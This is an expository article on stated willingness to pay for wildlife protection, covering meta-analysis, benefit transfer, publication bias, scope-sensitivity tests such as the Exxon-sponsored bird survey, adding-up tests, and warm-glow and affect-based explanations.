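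The result also depends on the form of the equation. Richardson and Loomis fitted a linear version to the same 67 estimates, in which raising the population change from 50 to 100 per cent adds only about $5 to what an ordinary household would pay and about $34 for a visitor. This version suggests that households hardly respond to the size of the change, whereas the other equation suggests that they respond almost in proportion to it. In *A Meta Analysis of Willingness to Pay Studies*, Lewis, Layton and Perez-Garcia also found considerable variation in the WTP predicted by the 38 plausible models whose results they averaged.

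If researchers randomly assign quantities to respondents within one survey, as they do with prices, any difference in the amounts offered is due to the quantity or to chance. Even without random assignment, a comparison within one survey holds the species, the year and the questionnaire constant. In a survey of Californian households that Richardson and Loomis include, people offered about $24 a year for a 50 per cent increase in gray whales and $27 for a 100 per cent increase, which implies an elasticity of less than 0.2.

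Across studies, Amuakwa-Mensah and colleagues found that WTP was about 30 per cent lower for payments into a trust fund than for a tax. But the Boulder County experiment, which compared a tax with donations directly, suggested that WTP was higher for donations. The difference across studies may arise because surveys that use taxes tend to concern different animals or better-run programmes.

### How far the averages can be trusted

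Government agencies use meta-regressions mainly to estimate values for species that nobody has surveyed, a practice known as benefit transfer. The transfer error, which is the percentage gap between a prediction and the figure from an actual survey, averaged 34 per cent for annual payments and 45 per cent for one-off payments in Richardson and Loomis's preferred equation. They used the equation to predict that a household would pay $88 in 2007 for a 50 per cent increase in sea otters. The only sea otter survey in their data, from 1984, had found a WTP of $40 to prevent a complete loss. The equation gives a higher figure for a smaller benefit partly because it increases predicted WTP by about 8 per cent every year.

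Those errors also make the equation look more accurate than it is, because it is predicting the same estimates that Richardson and Loomis used to fit it. Subroy and colleagues had an average error of 17 per cent when predicting estimates used to fit their equation and 48 per cent when predicting estimates left out of it. A quarter of the predictions for left-out estimates were within 10 per cent. With an error of 48 per cent, an equation would predict $52 or $148 where a survey would have found $100. Even a perfect prediction would only match the survey result, which may not be what people would really pay.

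Many of the original surveys were so poor that Subroy and colleagues had to discard them, often because respondents weren't told how likely the species was to die out without the programme. A few unusual studies can also change an average a lot. When Nobel and colleagues weighted contingent valuation estimates by the number of respondents, the mean was $234, but it fell to $64 once they removed outliers, which came from two publications.

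The published average may also be too high because of publication selection. Small surveys give erratic estimates, and researchers and journals may publish only the high or statistically significant ones. Researchers often check for this with a funnel plot, which graphs each estimate against the size or precision of its study. Estimates from small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, so a gap on the low side suggests that some are missing. The test works badly here because most surveys rule out negative WTP, so the plot would have a gap below zero even if every result were published.

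Nobel and colleagues therefore also compared estimates from peer-reviewed articles, which averaged $129, with estimates from reports and other work outside the journals, which averaged $39. After they adjusted for other differences between the studies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but they had only seven estimates from outside the journals, too few to rule out a substantial bias.

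Evidence of publication bias is stronger for surveys that ask what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Masterman and Viscusi estimated that it accounts for about 90 per cent of the average published value in that field. Surveys about species may be much less affected, but if the bias is similar, the typical household's stated willingness to pay is even lower than the published averages suggest.

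## Scope sensitivity: whether stated values rise with the number saved

### External and internal tests

Researchers can vary the quantity in a survey in two ways. In an external test, they divide respondents at random into groups and describe a different quantity to each. One group might hear about a plan to save 2,000 birds and another about a plan to save 20,000, and neither group knows about the other plan. In an internal test, each respondent values both plans.

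*Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) reports that people nearly always offer more for the larger quantity in internal tests, where the same person values both quantities. Critics think this proves little, because anyone who has just offered $20 for 2,000 birds can see that they should offer more for 20,000. Carson answers with a survey that asked people to value three successive rises in the water level of Mono Lake in California. They valued the second rise more than the first, but the third much less than either because it would topple many of the limestone towers the lake is famous for, so they were evidently not just offering more money for more water.

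External tests are harder to pass. They need larger samples because the people in the two groups differ in income and taste as well as in what they hear. Respondents also have nothing to compare the number with, so someone who hears only the figure of 20,000 birds may not know whether that is a lot.

Scope elasticity measures how strongly people respond. If mean WTP is W₁ for a quantity Q₁ and W₂ for a larger quantity Q₂, then

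scope elasticity = ln(W₂/W₁) / ln(Q₂/Q₁)

An elasticity of 1 means WTP rises in proportion to the quantity, and an elasticity of 0 means it does not rise at all. The table shows how much WTP rises at elasticities in between when the quantity rises a hundredfold.

| Scope elasticity | WTP for 100 times as much |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged |
| 0.1 | 1.6 times as high |
| 0.2 | 2.5 times as high |
| 0.5 | 10 times as high |
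| 1 | 100 times as high |

Most scope tests check whether the difference between W₁ and W₂ is statistically significant, meaning too large to put down to chance. They don't measure elasticity. Even an elasticity of 0.02 would produce a significant difference with enough respondents, and an elasticity of 0.5 might not with very few.

### The bird survey

After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to examine how well contingent valuation measures nonuse value. One of them read in a newspaper that more birds had died from landing in waste-oil ponds in the middle of the country than from the spill. The team chose the ponds as the subject of a survey because they were easy to explain and less likely than the spill to stir up strong feelings.

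*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports a survey carried out in May and June 1991 at two malls in the Atlanta area, far from the ponds. Recruiters stopped shoppers, and 1,205 people filled in a questionnaire on their own in about ten minutes. The questionnaire explained that new federal rules would make the owners of the ponds cover them with wire netting, and that oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. It then asked for the most the household would agree to pay each year. The three versions differed only in how many ducks, geese and other migratory waterfowl the netting would save.

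The team had tried out drafts on 199 people. Some of them had worried that children might fall into the ponds, so the final version explained that the ponds were in remote places. Even so, the researchers had to discard 29 per cent of the answers. Most of these gave no figure, and the rest were protests or implausibly large sums. These are the results from the other 855 respondents:

| Birds saved each year | Description of their share of the region's 8.5 million | Respondents | Mean WTP | Median WTP |
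|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1 percent" | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | "less than 1 percent" | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | "about 2 percent" | 281 | $88 | $25 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The elasticity between the smallest and largest numbers of birds is ln(88/80)/ln(100), or about 0.02. Households offered 4 cents per bird to save 2,000 birds, but less than 0.05 cents per bird to save 200,000.

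Chance can't explain why stated values changed so little with the number saved. Individual answers varied widely, so the true gap in stated value between the smallest and largest groups could plausibly be anywhere from about −$21 to +$37. But even $37 would mean an elasticity of only 0.08.

William Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass and a companion survey about oil spills to attract more attention. In the companion survey, some respondents valued local response centres that would prevent 90 per cent of the damage from small spills. Others valued the same centres plus regional ones, which would prevent 75 per cent of the damage from larger spills. People offered no more for the bigger programme, and those who named their own figure offered less for it on average.

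In the companion survey, 34 per cent of respondents said yes when asked whether their household would pay $1,000 a year. When people had to name their own figure, only 3 per cent named $1,000 or more. This gap casts doubt on the answers, because many of those who said yes were probably expressing support for the programme without imagining an actual bill. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that surveys of nonuse value were not valid or reliable enough to decide what a polluter should pay.

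### The wilderness tests

*Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation* (Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues, 2001) describes a similar test by the economist Peter Diamond and his colleagues, also sponsored by Exxon. Separate groups said what they would pay to prevent commercial logging in one of three wilderness areas in the western United States: Selway-Bitterroot (1.3 million acres), Bob Marshall (1.0 million) and Washakie (0.7 million). Diamond's team found no significant difference among their offers and concluded that such surveys do not measure economic preferences.

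Carson, who had worked on Alaska's survey and so had his own stake in the dispute, objected that their test ignored the order of the areas by size. He and a colleague, Flores, fitted a line relating offers to acreage and found that offers rose significantly with acreage. The line implies offers of about $23 for Washakie and $59 for Selway-Bitterroot, a more than proportional increase, which is suspicious. Because there are only three areas, and they differ in much besides size, the line can't show that acreage caused the increase.

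Carson's other comparison is more convincing. One group offered an average of $28.54 to protect Selway-Bitterroot alone, and another offered $78.90 to protect all 57 wilderness areas in the region, which together cover about ten times the acreage. The second offer is 2.8 times the first, a highly significant difference that gives an elasticity of 0.44. The response is well below proportional but much stronger than in the bird survey.

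### Carson's objections to the bird survey

Carson pointed out that the questionnaire gave the losses both as numbers of birds and as shares of the population. Someone who looked only at the shares would have seen three very small losses. This may partly explain why stated values changed little with the number of birds, but not why people offered an average of about $80 to prevent so small a loss.

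Carson also suspected that a few very large offers were obscuring a real relationship. When he left the highest and lowest answers out of the averages, WTP rose significantly with the share of birds saved. His equation predicts $47 plus about $8.50 for each percentage point, or roughly $64 for the largest programme. The elasticity is still only about 0.07, and the equation implies that a household would pay $47 to save no birds. Carson conceded that, if one accepts a quick survey in a shopping mall as evidence, this one probably supports insensitivity.

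Carson did not think the finding of no significant difference should be accepted. Nearly half of the respondents were in their twenties, they had no interviewer to keep them focused, and their incomes and attitudes explained little of the variation in their offers. Two other researchers sponsored by Exxon, David Schkade and John Payne, had given the same questionnaire to 87 people, who thought aloud as they answered with an interviewer in the room. They too found no significant difference. Carson reanalysed their data with a test that took account of the ranking of the three quantities by size, and found a significant one. Without the six largest offers, the means were $38, $45 and $61. So in Carson's analysis, people offered about 60 per cent more to save a hundred times as many birds.

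Kevin Boyle, who worked on the original survey with Desvousges and colleagues, later suggested that external tests are stricter than everyday choices. Shoppers can compare alternatives side by side to judge what the better one is worth, but people who see only one number have to judge it in isolation, and few of them know how many ducks there are.

Carson's broadest argument was that the critics had overlooked most of the evidence. He listed more than 30 surveys that had found a significant effect of scope by comparing separate groups, including 19 about goods with substantial nonuse value. He blamed most of the failures on small samples, poor descriptions or scenarios that people didn't believe. In a Kentucky survey, for instance, respondents offered less to preserve all the state's horse farms than to preserve three-quarters of them, probably because they doubted that anyone could save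 every farm. Wildlife surveys can also fail if both groups end up valuing the same thing. This can happen when one group is told that buying a forest will protect two endangered species and another is told that it will protect five, but the first group realises that all five live in the same forest.

The list disproves the claim, first raised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in the 1980s, that responses to such surveys are generally insensitive to quantity. It is less useful for judging how often responses are sensitive, because Carson was collecting surveys that showed sensitivity. He counted differences significant at the 10 per cent level, a lenient standard, and included some surveys in which only part of the comparison showed sensitivity. Heberlein and colleagues counted 4 of the 22 studies in his review as outright failures and two as mixed, which they saw as a serious problem for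 the theory that stated values rise with quantity.

Carson also cited 616 comparisons between survey estimates and estimates from people's actual behaviour. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98, which would be impossible if people offered about $30 for everything. But behaviour mainly reflects use value, so these comparisons provide little evidence of how people value animals they will never see.

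### Tests on endangered and threatened wildlife

Several of the surveys on Carson's list concern endangered animals, and some varied the chance of survival rather than the number of animals. One, by John Whitehead in 1992, gave people different probabilities that sea turtles would die out in North Carolina. Another, by Brown, Layton and Lazo, varied the probability of preserving the northern spotted owl. Both found that willingness to pay responded significantly to the probability, as one would expect from people who care about a species' survival.

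Giraud, Loomis and Johnson (1999), in *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife*, compared what people would pay to protect one species with what they would pay to protect many. The smaller programme would protect the Mexican spotted owl, which had a population of about 2,200. The larger one would protect all 62 threatened and endangered species that live only in the Four Corners region, where Utah, Colorado, New Mexico and Arizona meet. In the external test, which compared separate groups, people offered significantly more for the 62 species than for the owl. In the internal test, which compared two answers from the same people, the difference was not significant.

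This is the reverse of the usual pattern, and it is hard to explain. If people merely wanted to appear consistent, the internal test should have been easier to pass. The questionnaire may partly explain the result. In her doctoral thesis, *Testing for Robustness of Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation Willingness to Pay Estimates*, Giraud (1999) used four versions that varied the question order and paired the 62 species with either the owl or nine kinds of fish. She found some evidence that the order affected people's answers, and that the value of the larger programme depended on which smaller one appeared with it. A survey may therefore pass the test in one version and fail it in another.

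The clearest failure involving a wild animal comes from northern Wisconsin, which had about 200 wolves in the 1990s. Heberlein and colleagues asked property owners the most they would give, as a one-time payment to a state trust fund, to raise the number to 300 or 800. Each person valued one target in a telephone interview and the other about two weeks later. In the first interview, which works as an external test, the mean was $42 for 300 wolves and $40 for 800, even though the larger programme would have added six times as many wolves.

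In a questionnaire before the interviews, these people had distinguished between the numbers, saying they would be much more satisfied with 300 wolves than with 800. One man, who offered $500 for 300 wolves and $100 for 800, explained that so many wolves would provoke a public backlash, which would be bad for the wolves too. Another 42 per cent offered nothing for either number. An average that hardly changes can therefore include some people who want more wolves, some who want fewer and many who don't want to pay for any.

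Respondents answered other parts of the same survey differently. They offered $107 to maintain water quality in the four lakes of the Minocqua chain and $260 to maintain it in all of the area's roughly 2,300 lakes, but only 41 per cent offered more for all the lakes than for the four. They offered $173 to protect biodiversity in their own two counties and $125 to protect it in the whole of northern Wisconsin, which is inconsistent because northern Wisconsin includes those counties. When the researchers later interviewed some respondents about their answers on lakes, they found that people often thought of the smaller area as the place where they had a house and felt responsible, rather than as part of the larger area.

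Other surveys pass the test but don't show how much the quantity matters. Mullarkey and Bishop (1999), in *Sensitivity to Scope*, asked people in Wisconsin what they would pay to route a new highway around 110 acres of wetland. They told one group that the state planned to create new wetlands to replace some of what the road would destroy. They didn't tell the second group, which therefore believed it had more to lose. When they counted only people who said they would definitely pay, the mean was $13.68 in the first group and $20.77 in the second, a significant difference. The second group offered 52 per cent more, but nobody can say whether that is enough, because there is no common measure of how much more it stood to lose.

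### How much response is enough

The NOAA panel had always wanted more than a statistically significant difference. In a 1994 addendum to its report, its members explained that they objected to answers that were "implausibly unresponsive" to the size of the damage. They thought it foolish to define sensitivity by a statistical test alone, since the result would depend on how many people the researchers interviewed. But they did not say how large an adequate response would be.

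In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) argued that researchers had been checking whether the response to scope was statistically significant when they should have been checking how large it was. To judge the size, they promoted an adding-up test, which Diamond had proposed in the 1990s.

Suppose that programme A would save a species of whale and programme B a species of seal. A household would pay at most $50 for A. Once it has A and has paid for it, it would pay at most $20 more for B. In the notation used earlier for WTP, with y for income and v for how well off the household is,

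v(A, y − 50) = v(neither, y)

v(A and B, y − 50 − 20) = v(A, y − 50)

The right-hand side of the second line is the same as the left-hand side of the first, so

v(A and B, y − 70) = v(neither, y)

If a household would pay $50 for programme A, and $20 for programme B once A is in place, it must be willing to pay exactly $70 for both together. To test this, researchers ask separate groups about A, about B once A is in place, and about both. Answers of $50, $20 and $55 would be inconsistent, because the same two programmes would be worth $70 when valued in two steps but $55 when valued together.

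An ordinary scope test could miss this, because people offered more for both animals than for the whale alone, and the extra $5 would be statistically significant in a large enough sample. The adding-up test doesn't assume that WTP should be proportional to anything. If people care much less about the seal once the whale is safe, they can offer $5 for it, and $55 for both is then the correct answer. It also doesn't matter if a household would offer $40 for the seal alone, because the test doesn't add up offers made in isolation.

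The drawback is that the people who value B must imagine that A is already in place and that they have already paid for it. If they forget the payment, they have more money to spend than the theory assumes, although the difference should be slight for sums this small. It is probably a bigger problem if they don't believe that A is in place, or are still thinking about A when they name a price for B. Such tests also need more groups of respondents, which makes them expensive.

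Desvousges, Mathews and Train found only three surveys with the answers needed to judge the size of the response. They focused mainly on a survey about water pollution that Chapman and others had carried out in 2009, and argued that its scope effect was statistically significant but too small. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that this criticism was invalid because the critics had misinterpreted the survey.

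By then the critics had run their own test. In *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality* (2015), Desvousges, Mathews and Train divided a package of water improvements into parts, each valued as an addition to the ones before, and found that the values of the parts did not sum to the value of the whole. Whitehead, whose sea turtle survey was on Carson's list, reanalysed their data in *A replication of willingness-to-pay estimates*. He reports that the share of people voting yes sometimes rose with the price, fell too slowly overall, and stayed high even at the highest prices. With data like these, the mean depends heavily on how the analyst calculates it. Under two of three other standard methods, the sum of the parts did not differ significantly from the value of the whole.

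This weakens the critics' result but doesn't show that the survey worked. Noisy data make differences hard to detect. This helps the critics in a scope test, where they expect no difference between small and large programmes, but helps the defenders in an adding-up test, where they expect no difference between the parts and the whole. In 2020, Desvousges, Mathews and Train pointed out an error in Whitehead's analysis and accused him of eleven others. Whitehead (2024) accepted the first, said that correcting it left his conclusions unchanged, and defended most of the rest as standard practice.

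### Elasticity as a measure of adequacy

Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, preferred a simpler approach. He argued that researchers should consider the economic significance of a response to scope as well as its statistical significance, and elasticity is one way to measure this. It doesn't require extra groups of respondents or ask respondents to imagine an earlier purchase.

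Judging whether stated values rise enough with the number saved requires a standard, and economists do not agree on one. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, report that Whitehead accepted any elasticity significantly above zero as plausible, while Burrows and colleagues suggested a minimum of 0.2 or 0.5. Economic theory provides no basis for choosing between these standards, because Amiran and Hagen proved in 2010 that people with perfectly orderly preferences can have an elasticity arbitrarily close to zero. People may also want some of a good but very little more of it. In a survey by Kontoleon and Swanson about giant panda habitat, WTP was $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares, but almost nothing for an additional hectare once there were 200.

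Lopes and Kipperberg's own survey shows how much the verdict can depend on the method. In 2013, 1,400 Norwegians learned that a shipping accident would cause an oil spill in the Lofoten Islands within ten years unless the government took further precautions. Each person read about a spill of one of four sizes, with figures for the birds and seals it would kill and the length of coast it would soil, and voted on a yearly tax to prevent it. Mean WTP rose steadily:

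| Size of spill | Mean WTP per household per year |
|---|---|
| Small | NOK 1,086 |
| Medium | NOK 1,418 |
| Large | NOK 1,639 |
| Very large | NOK 1,869 |

The difference between the smallest and largest spills was significant, but a test that averaged all six possible comparisons found no significant effect. When Lopes and Kipperberg estimated the means with a method that makes fewer assumptions about how WTP varies between people, the means ranged more narrowly, from NOK 1,141 for the small spill to NOK 1,327 for the very large one.

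They put the elasticity between the smallest and largest spills at 0.27. When they allowed for how likely each respondent thought such a spill was, it rose to 0.41, which supports Carson's point that people discount scenarios they don't believe. Both figures, however, come from a different formula, known as arc elasticity:

arc elasticity = [(W₂ − W₁)/W̄] / [(Q₂ − Q₁)/Q̄]

Here W̄ is the average of the two WTP figures and Q̄ the average of the two quantities. This formula gives nearly the same answer as the logarithmic one for small changes, but not for large ones, because the difference between two positive quantities can never be more than twice their average. A thousandfold increase therefore counts as little more than a fiftyfold one. In the bird survey, using this formula would raise the elasticity from 0.02 to 0.05. Lopes and Kipperberg's figures imply that the very large spill would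 soil at least fifty times as much coast as the small one, so the logarithmic formula would lower their elasticity from 0.27 to at most 0.14, which is below even the lower of the two proposed minimums.

The next table applies the logarithmic formula to all the external tests above that give both quantities and sums.

| Comparison | Increase in quantity | Mean WTP | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional wolves in Wisconsin | 6 times | $42 and $40 | −0.03 |
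| Birds, mall survey | 100 times | $80 and $88 | 0.02 |
| Birds, think-aloud survey without the six largest offers | 100 times | $38 and $61 | 0.10 |
| Wisconsin lakes | About 575 times | $107 and $260 | 0.14 |
| Norwegian oil spills | At least 50 times | NOK 1,086 and 1,869 | 0.14 at most |
| Wilderness areas | 10 times | $29 and $79 | 0.44 |

Six comparisons are not a representative sample, and the wolf comparison is a poor test because many respondents did not want 800 wolves. But the last four all show a statistically significant response, at least on Carson's analysis of the think-aloud data, and none is close to proportional. Both sides therefore have some support. People's offers often do rise with the quantity, as Carson maintained, but usually by so little that a value per animal is meaningless outside the survey that produced it. For example, the mall shoppers offered 4 cents per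 bird to save 2,000 birds, and at that rate a household would pay $8,000 a year to save 200,000.

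## Warm glow, feeling and attitude as explanations of insensitivity to numbers

The mall shoppers may have offered about the same sum for any number of birds because they wanted the satisfaction of helping. Economists call this satisfaction, apart from what the gift achieves, a warm glow. Psychologists have proposed two other explanations. One is that people judge by a feeling that is about as strong for one animal as for many. The other is that the dollar figure expresses how strongly the respondent feels about the issue rather than a price. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions about when numbers should start to matter.

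### Andreoni's model of giving

In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, Andreoni (1990) used warm glow to explain a puzzle about charity. Economists had assumed that donors care only about what they and the cause end up with. Suppose Helen plans to give $50 to protect grizzly bears, but the government then taxes her $50 and spends it on the bears. Under that assumption, she would cancel her gift, because the tax would already have cost her $50 and provided $50 for the bears. Real donors reduce their gifts by much less. Andreoni pointed out that the assumption also implies that the share of people who give should shrink towards zero as the economy grows, which is hard to reconcile with widespread giving to charities such as the American Red Cross.

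He therefore wrote a donor's wellbeing as

U(x, G, g)

where x is Helen's own consumption, G is everyone's total spending on the bears, and g is her own gift. Her gift counts twice, once as part of G and once for its own sake. A pure altruist cares only about x and G. A pure egoist cares only about x and g. Someone who cares about all three is an impure altruist.

If Helen is a pure egoist with income y, she chooses the gift g that maximises U(y − g, g). The total G is not in this function, so what happens to the bears does not affect her choice. For example, if her wellbeing is 0.999 ln(x) + 0.001 ln(g), where x = y − g, she gives a thousandth of her income, or $50 out of $50,000. She would give the same $50 whether it saved one bear, a hundred bears or none.

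*Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation* (Bishop, 2018) uses two thought experiments to separate concern for the bears from warm glow. In the first, Helen cannot give, but a stranger gives $50 in her place. If she would pay something to bring this about, she cares about the bears. In the second, Helen gives $50 and another donor withdraws $50, so the bears gain nothing. If she would still pay for the chance to give, she is paying for warm glow.

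Real donors seem to fall between the extremes. *Impact or Responsibility* (2026), a paper on motives for giving, cites research in which charities' quality ratings influenced donations, but also research in which people would pay little to learn what their donations achieve.

Bishop argues that warm glow should make people fail a scope test only if a large share of them are close to pure egoists, because an impure altruist still gets something from each extra bear. He is right about the direction of the effect, but warm glow can still make the response very small. Suppose Helen would pay $25 for the glow of helping birds, plus 5 cents for the survival of 2,000 birds or $5 for the survival of 200,000. Her payment for the birds' survival is proportional to their number, but her total offer rises only from $25.05 to $30, an elasticity of 0.04.

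### Buying moral satisfaction

Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, applied this idea to surveys. They telephoned residents of the Vancouver region and divided them into three groups. The first group valued a list of seven environmental services, including wildlife protection, clean water and preparing for disasters. These people then said how much of their total should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that should go to rescue equipment and personnel. The second group started with disaster preparedness, and the third valued only the rescue equipment and personnel. Bishop gives the means:

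| Good | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

The groups' first answers were about the same, with no significant difference between the medians, although the first group was asked to value far more than the third. The value people placed on the rescue equipment and personnel ranged from $14 to $123, depending on what they had valued before it.

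Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that respondents were buying moral satisfaction, and that a good cause provides about as much satisfaction as a broader cause that includes it. In a second study, they asked people to rate the moral satisfaction of contributing to various causes. These ratings predicted fairly well how the causes ranked by other people's willingness to pay.

The economists V. Kerry Smith and Glenn Harrison challenged the paper the same year. The paper's evidence has some clear weaknesses. A phrase such as "improved disaster preparedness" is vague when heard over the telephone, so the second and third groups may have pictured much the same thing. The first group's later answers were also shares of a sum they had already named, and their $29 for disaster preparedness was more than the roughly $19 that each of the seven services would get if the $136 were divided equally. Carson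 and Mitchell showed in 1995 that economic theory allows a good to be worth less when it is valued after others, though several economists doubt that this could justify gaps as large as these. The satisfaction ratings are not conclusive either, because people presumably get more satisfaction from helping causes they think are more important.

Bishop also complains that critics use "warm glow" for two different things. Andreoni's donors give up money because giving makes them feel good. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman meant survey respondents who enjoy naming a large sum for a good cause because nobody will collect it. Bishop calls this the "good feelings" hypothesis. If it is true, stated WTP is too high, but the problem should disappear once people believe that their answers could lead to a real bill. Andreoni's warm glow could persist even then, since his donors actually pay.

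### Removing the warm glow

Nunes and Schokkaert (2001), in *Warm Glow and Embedding in Contingent Valuation*, tried to measure warm glow and subtract it. In 1997, interviewers asked 1,678 people across Portugal about protecting the Alentejo Natural Park, on the country's southwest coast, from commercial tourism. They asked some people about protecting the park's wilderness areas, others about its recreation areas, and others about both. People offered a mean of 9,800 escudos for the wilderness areas, 7,600 for the recreation areas and 9,300 for both, so they offered no more for the whole park than for the wilderness areas alone.

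The respondents also said how far they agreed with 26 statements, such as "I am happy with myself whenever I give" to a national fundraising campaign. Nunes and Schokkaert used factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to go together, to score each person on three motives: using the park, caring that wildlife exists, and warm glow. People with higher warm-glow scores offered more for every programme. The researchers then estimated what each person would have offered with the warm-glow score of a "Mr. Scrooge", who completely disagrees with all the main statements about giving.

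These "dry" values came to about 2,700 and 3,500 escudos for the two parts of the park and 6,000 for the whole. (*Identifying the warm glow effect in contingent valuation*, the version published in 2003, calls them "cold" values.) People now valued the whole significantly more than either part, which passes the scope test, and about as much as the two parts together, which passes the stricter adding-up test.

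The result depends on a fragile estimate. The equation treats warm glow as multiplying a person's offer. If it multiplied the offers for all three programmes by the same factor, removing it would shrink them all in the same proportion, and the joint programme would still be worth no more than the wilderness alone. The joint programme was worth more once warm glow was removed because the estimated effect of warm glow was only about half as strong for it as for the other two. Yet when Nunes and Schokkaert tested whether the effect differed between the programmes, they found no significant difference.

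The warm-glow score may also measure more than pleasure in giving. Of the five main statements behind it, one is about finding it hard to refuse people who beg and another about liking to contribute to causes like environmental protection. Someone who donates out of concern for nature would agree with the second, so the procedure may remove some real concern for the park along with the warm glow. Nunes and Schokkaert call their scope results provisional but are more confident that warm glow raises the sums people offer.

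### Judging by feeling

Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, looked for the cause in how people arrive at a value, rather than in what they get from giving. When people calculate, the value they place on something rises fairly steadily with its quantity. When they go by feeling, they respond to whether there is anything there at all, and hardly to how much of it there is. For n animals saved, the two extremes look like this:

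- calculation: V(n) = k × n
- feeling: V(0) = 0, and V(n) = c for any n of 1 or more

Real valuations would lie somewhere in between, and closer to the second line when the subject is moving.

In a well-known experiment, participants said how much they would donate to save either one endangered panda or four. Some saw a cute picture for each panda and others saw a dot. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Enough Is Enough*, those who saw dots offered significantly more for four pandas than for one, but those who saw pictures offered no more for four. Both groups had the same information about how many pandas they could save, so the difference must come from how the experimenters represented the pandas.

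Feeling may even weaken as numbers grow. In an experiment in *Compassion Fade* (2014), participants offered an average of 37.7 Swedish kronor when the appeal was for one child and 26.3 when it was for two. They also reported more positive feelings when there was one child, and this difference in feeling statistically accounted for the difference in donations.

Replication offers limited support for the theory. Feldman and Tam (2021), in *Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) replication & extension*, repeated the second original study, which compared music books with cash, but not the panda experiment. The open-science group FORRT lists this as the only replication of *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* in its online atlas and records the outcome as mixed. As the theory predicts, monetary value affected people's answers about music books less than their answers about cash. But this contrast explained only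 about 1 per cent of the variation in the answers, compared with 2 per cent in the original.

The theory may also work less well for remote causes. *Frozen by stress* (Li, Liu and Li, 2019) cites research by Chang and Pham in which relying on feeling made people less sensitive to quantity in decisions that seemed close, but not in decisions that seemed distant. If that holds generally, feeling should explain more of the insensitivity to numbers in responses to an appeal with a panda's photograph than in responses to a survey on an obscure fish in another state.

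### Dollars as a measure of attitude

Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade went further in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (1999). They argued that naming a sum in a survey is much like marking a scale from "not important" to "extremely important". A question about birds and oil calls to mind a typical case, or prototype, such as an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil. The respondent picks a sum that seems to match the strength of their reaction to that image. The number of birds isn't part of the image, so it has little effect on the sum.

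Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, showed people one-line descriptions of environmental, health and other public problems, each with a possible remedy. Some people said how much they would contribute. Others rated the remedy or the personal satisfaction of contributing. The problems ranked in much the same order on each measure, as one would expect if all the measures reflected the same attitude.

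This would also help explain why individual answers vary so much. A rating scale has a top and a bottom, but nobody tells respondents how many dollars stand for "quite upset". Two people who feel equally strongly might write $20 and $200. How people rank causes could then be informative even though the dollar amounts are close to arbitrary.

Attitudes alone can't explain the results of the *Exxon Valdez* survey, in which support for the escort ships was about half as high at the top price as at the lowest. Everyone heard about the same oil spill, so many respondents must have treated the price as a cost. The attitude explanation is more convincing for surveys that ask people to come up with a figure than for those that ask them to vote on one.

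### Seeing one quantity or several

Numbers usually matter more when people can compare them. Psychologists use the term "separate evaluation" when people see one option alone, and "joint evaluation" when they see several side by side. An external scope test uses separate evaluation, and an internal scope test uses joint evaluation.

In *When Is More Better?*, Hsee, Rottenstreich and Xiao (2005) attribute part of the difference in people's sensitivity to numbers to whether a quantity means anything to them by itself. In their example, as given by the Association for Psychological Science, a traveller who knows nothing about jade may value a 10-carat stone in one shop about as highly as an equally ignorant shopper values a 15-carat stone in another. If she sees both stones together, she can tell which is bigger. A jeweller doesn't need the comparison, because he knows what 10 carats are worth.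 Most people asked in a survey to value a number of birds are like the traveller, because they don't know enough to judge that number by itself.

When a quantity is hard to judge, people rely on something easier to judge, which can lead them to prefer the smaller amount. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) reports that people who saw only one dinner set rated a set of 24 intact pieces above a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People also valued 7 ounces of ice cream in an overfilled cup above 8 ounces in an underfilled one. Both preferences reversed when people saw the options together. The broken pieces and the underfilled cup were easy to notice, but the number of pieces or ounces meant little without a comparison.

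Joint evaluation doesn't necessarily give the right answer. Hsee and his colleagues warn that it can exaggerate differences people would barely notice in ordinary life, as when someone takes a tedious job because it pays $70,000 instead of $60,000. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021), a replication of two related experiments, found mixed support for this idea. In any case, comparing ducks with jade overlooks that the ducks' lives do not depend on how the donor experiences the result. A donor who sees only one appeal may never notice that the other would have saved a hundred times as many animals, but those animals still die. If the aim is to save as many as possible, joint evaluation at least makes the relevant number visible.

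### Evidence that separates the explanations

The three accounts predict different results when researchers change the survey:

| Change | Warm glow | Feeling | Attitude expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots instead of pictures | Little effect | Numbers matter more | Numbers matter more if no vivid image comes to mind |
| A tax instead of a gift | Numbers matter more | Little effect | Little effect |
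| An ordinary product instead of a good cause | Numbers matter more | Depends on how much feeling the product arouses | Numbers matter more |

The panda experiment supports feeling or attitude over warm glow, but not decisively. In a later version of their work, Hsee and Rottenstreich (2006) themselves describe a donation as giving moral satisfaction. A donor might get the same glow from helping one photographed panda as from helping four, but judge the worth of helping pandas shown as dots by counting the dots. Feeling would then explain why the glow doesn't grow with the number of pandas.

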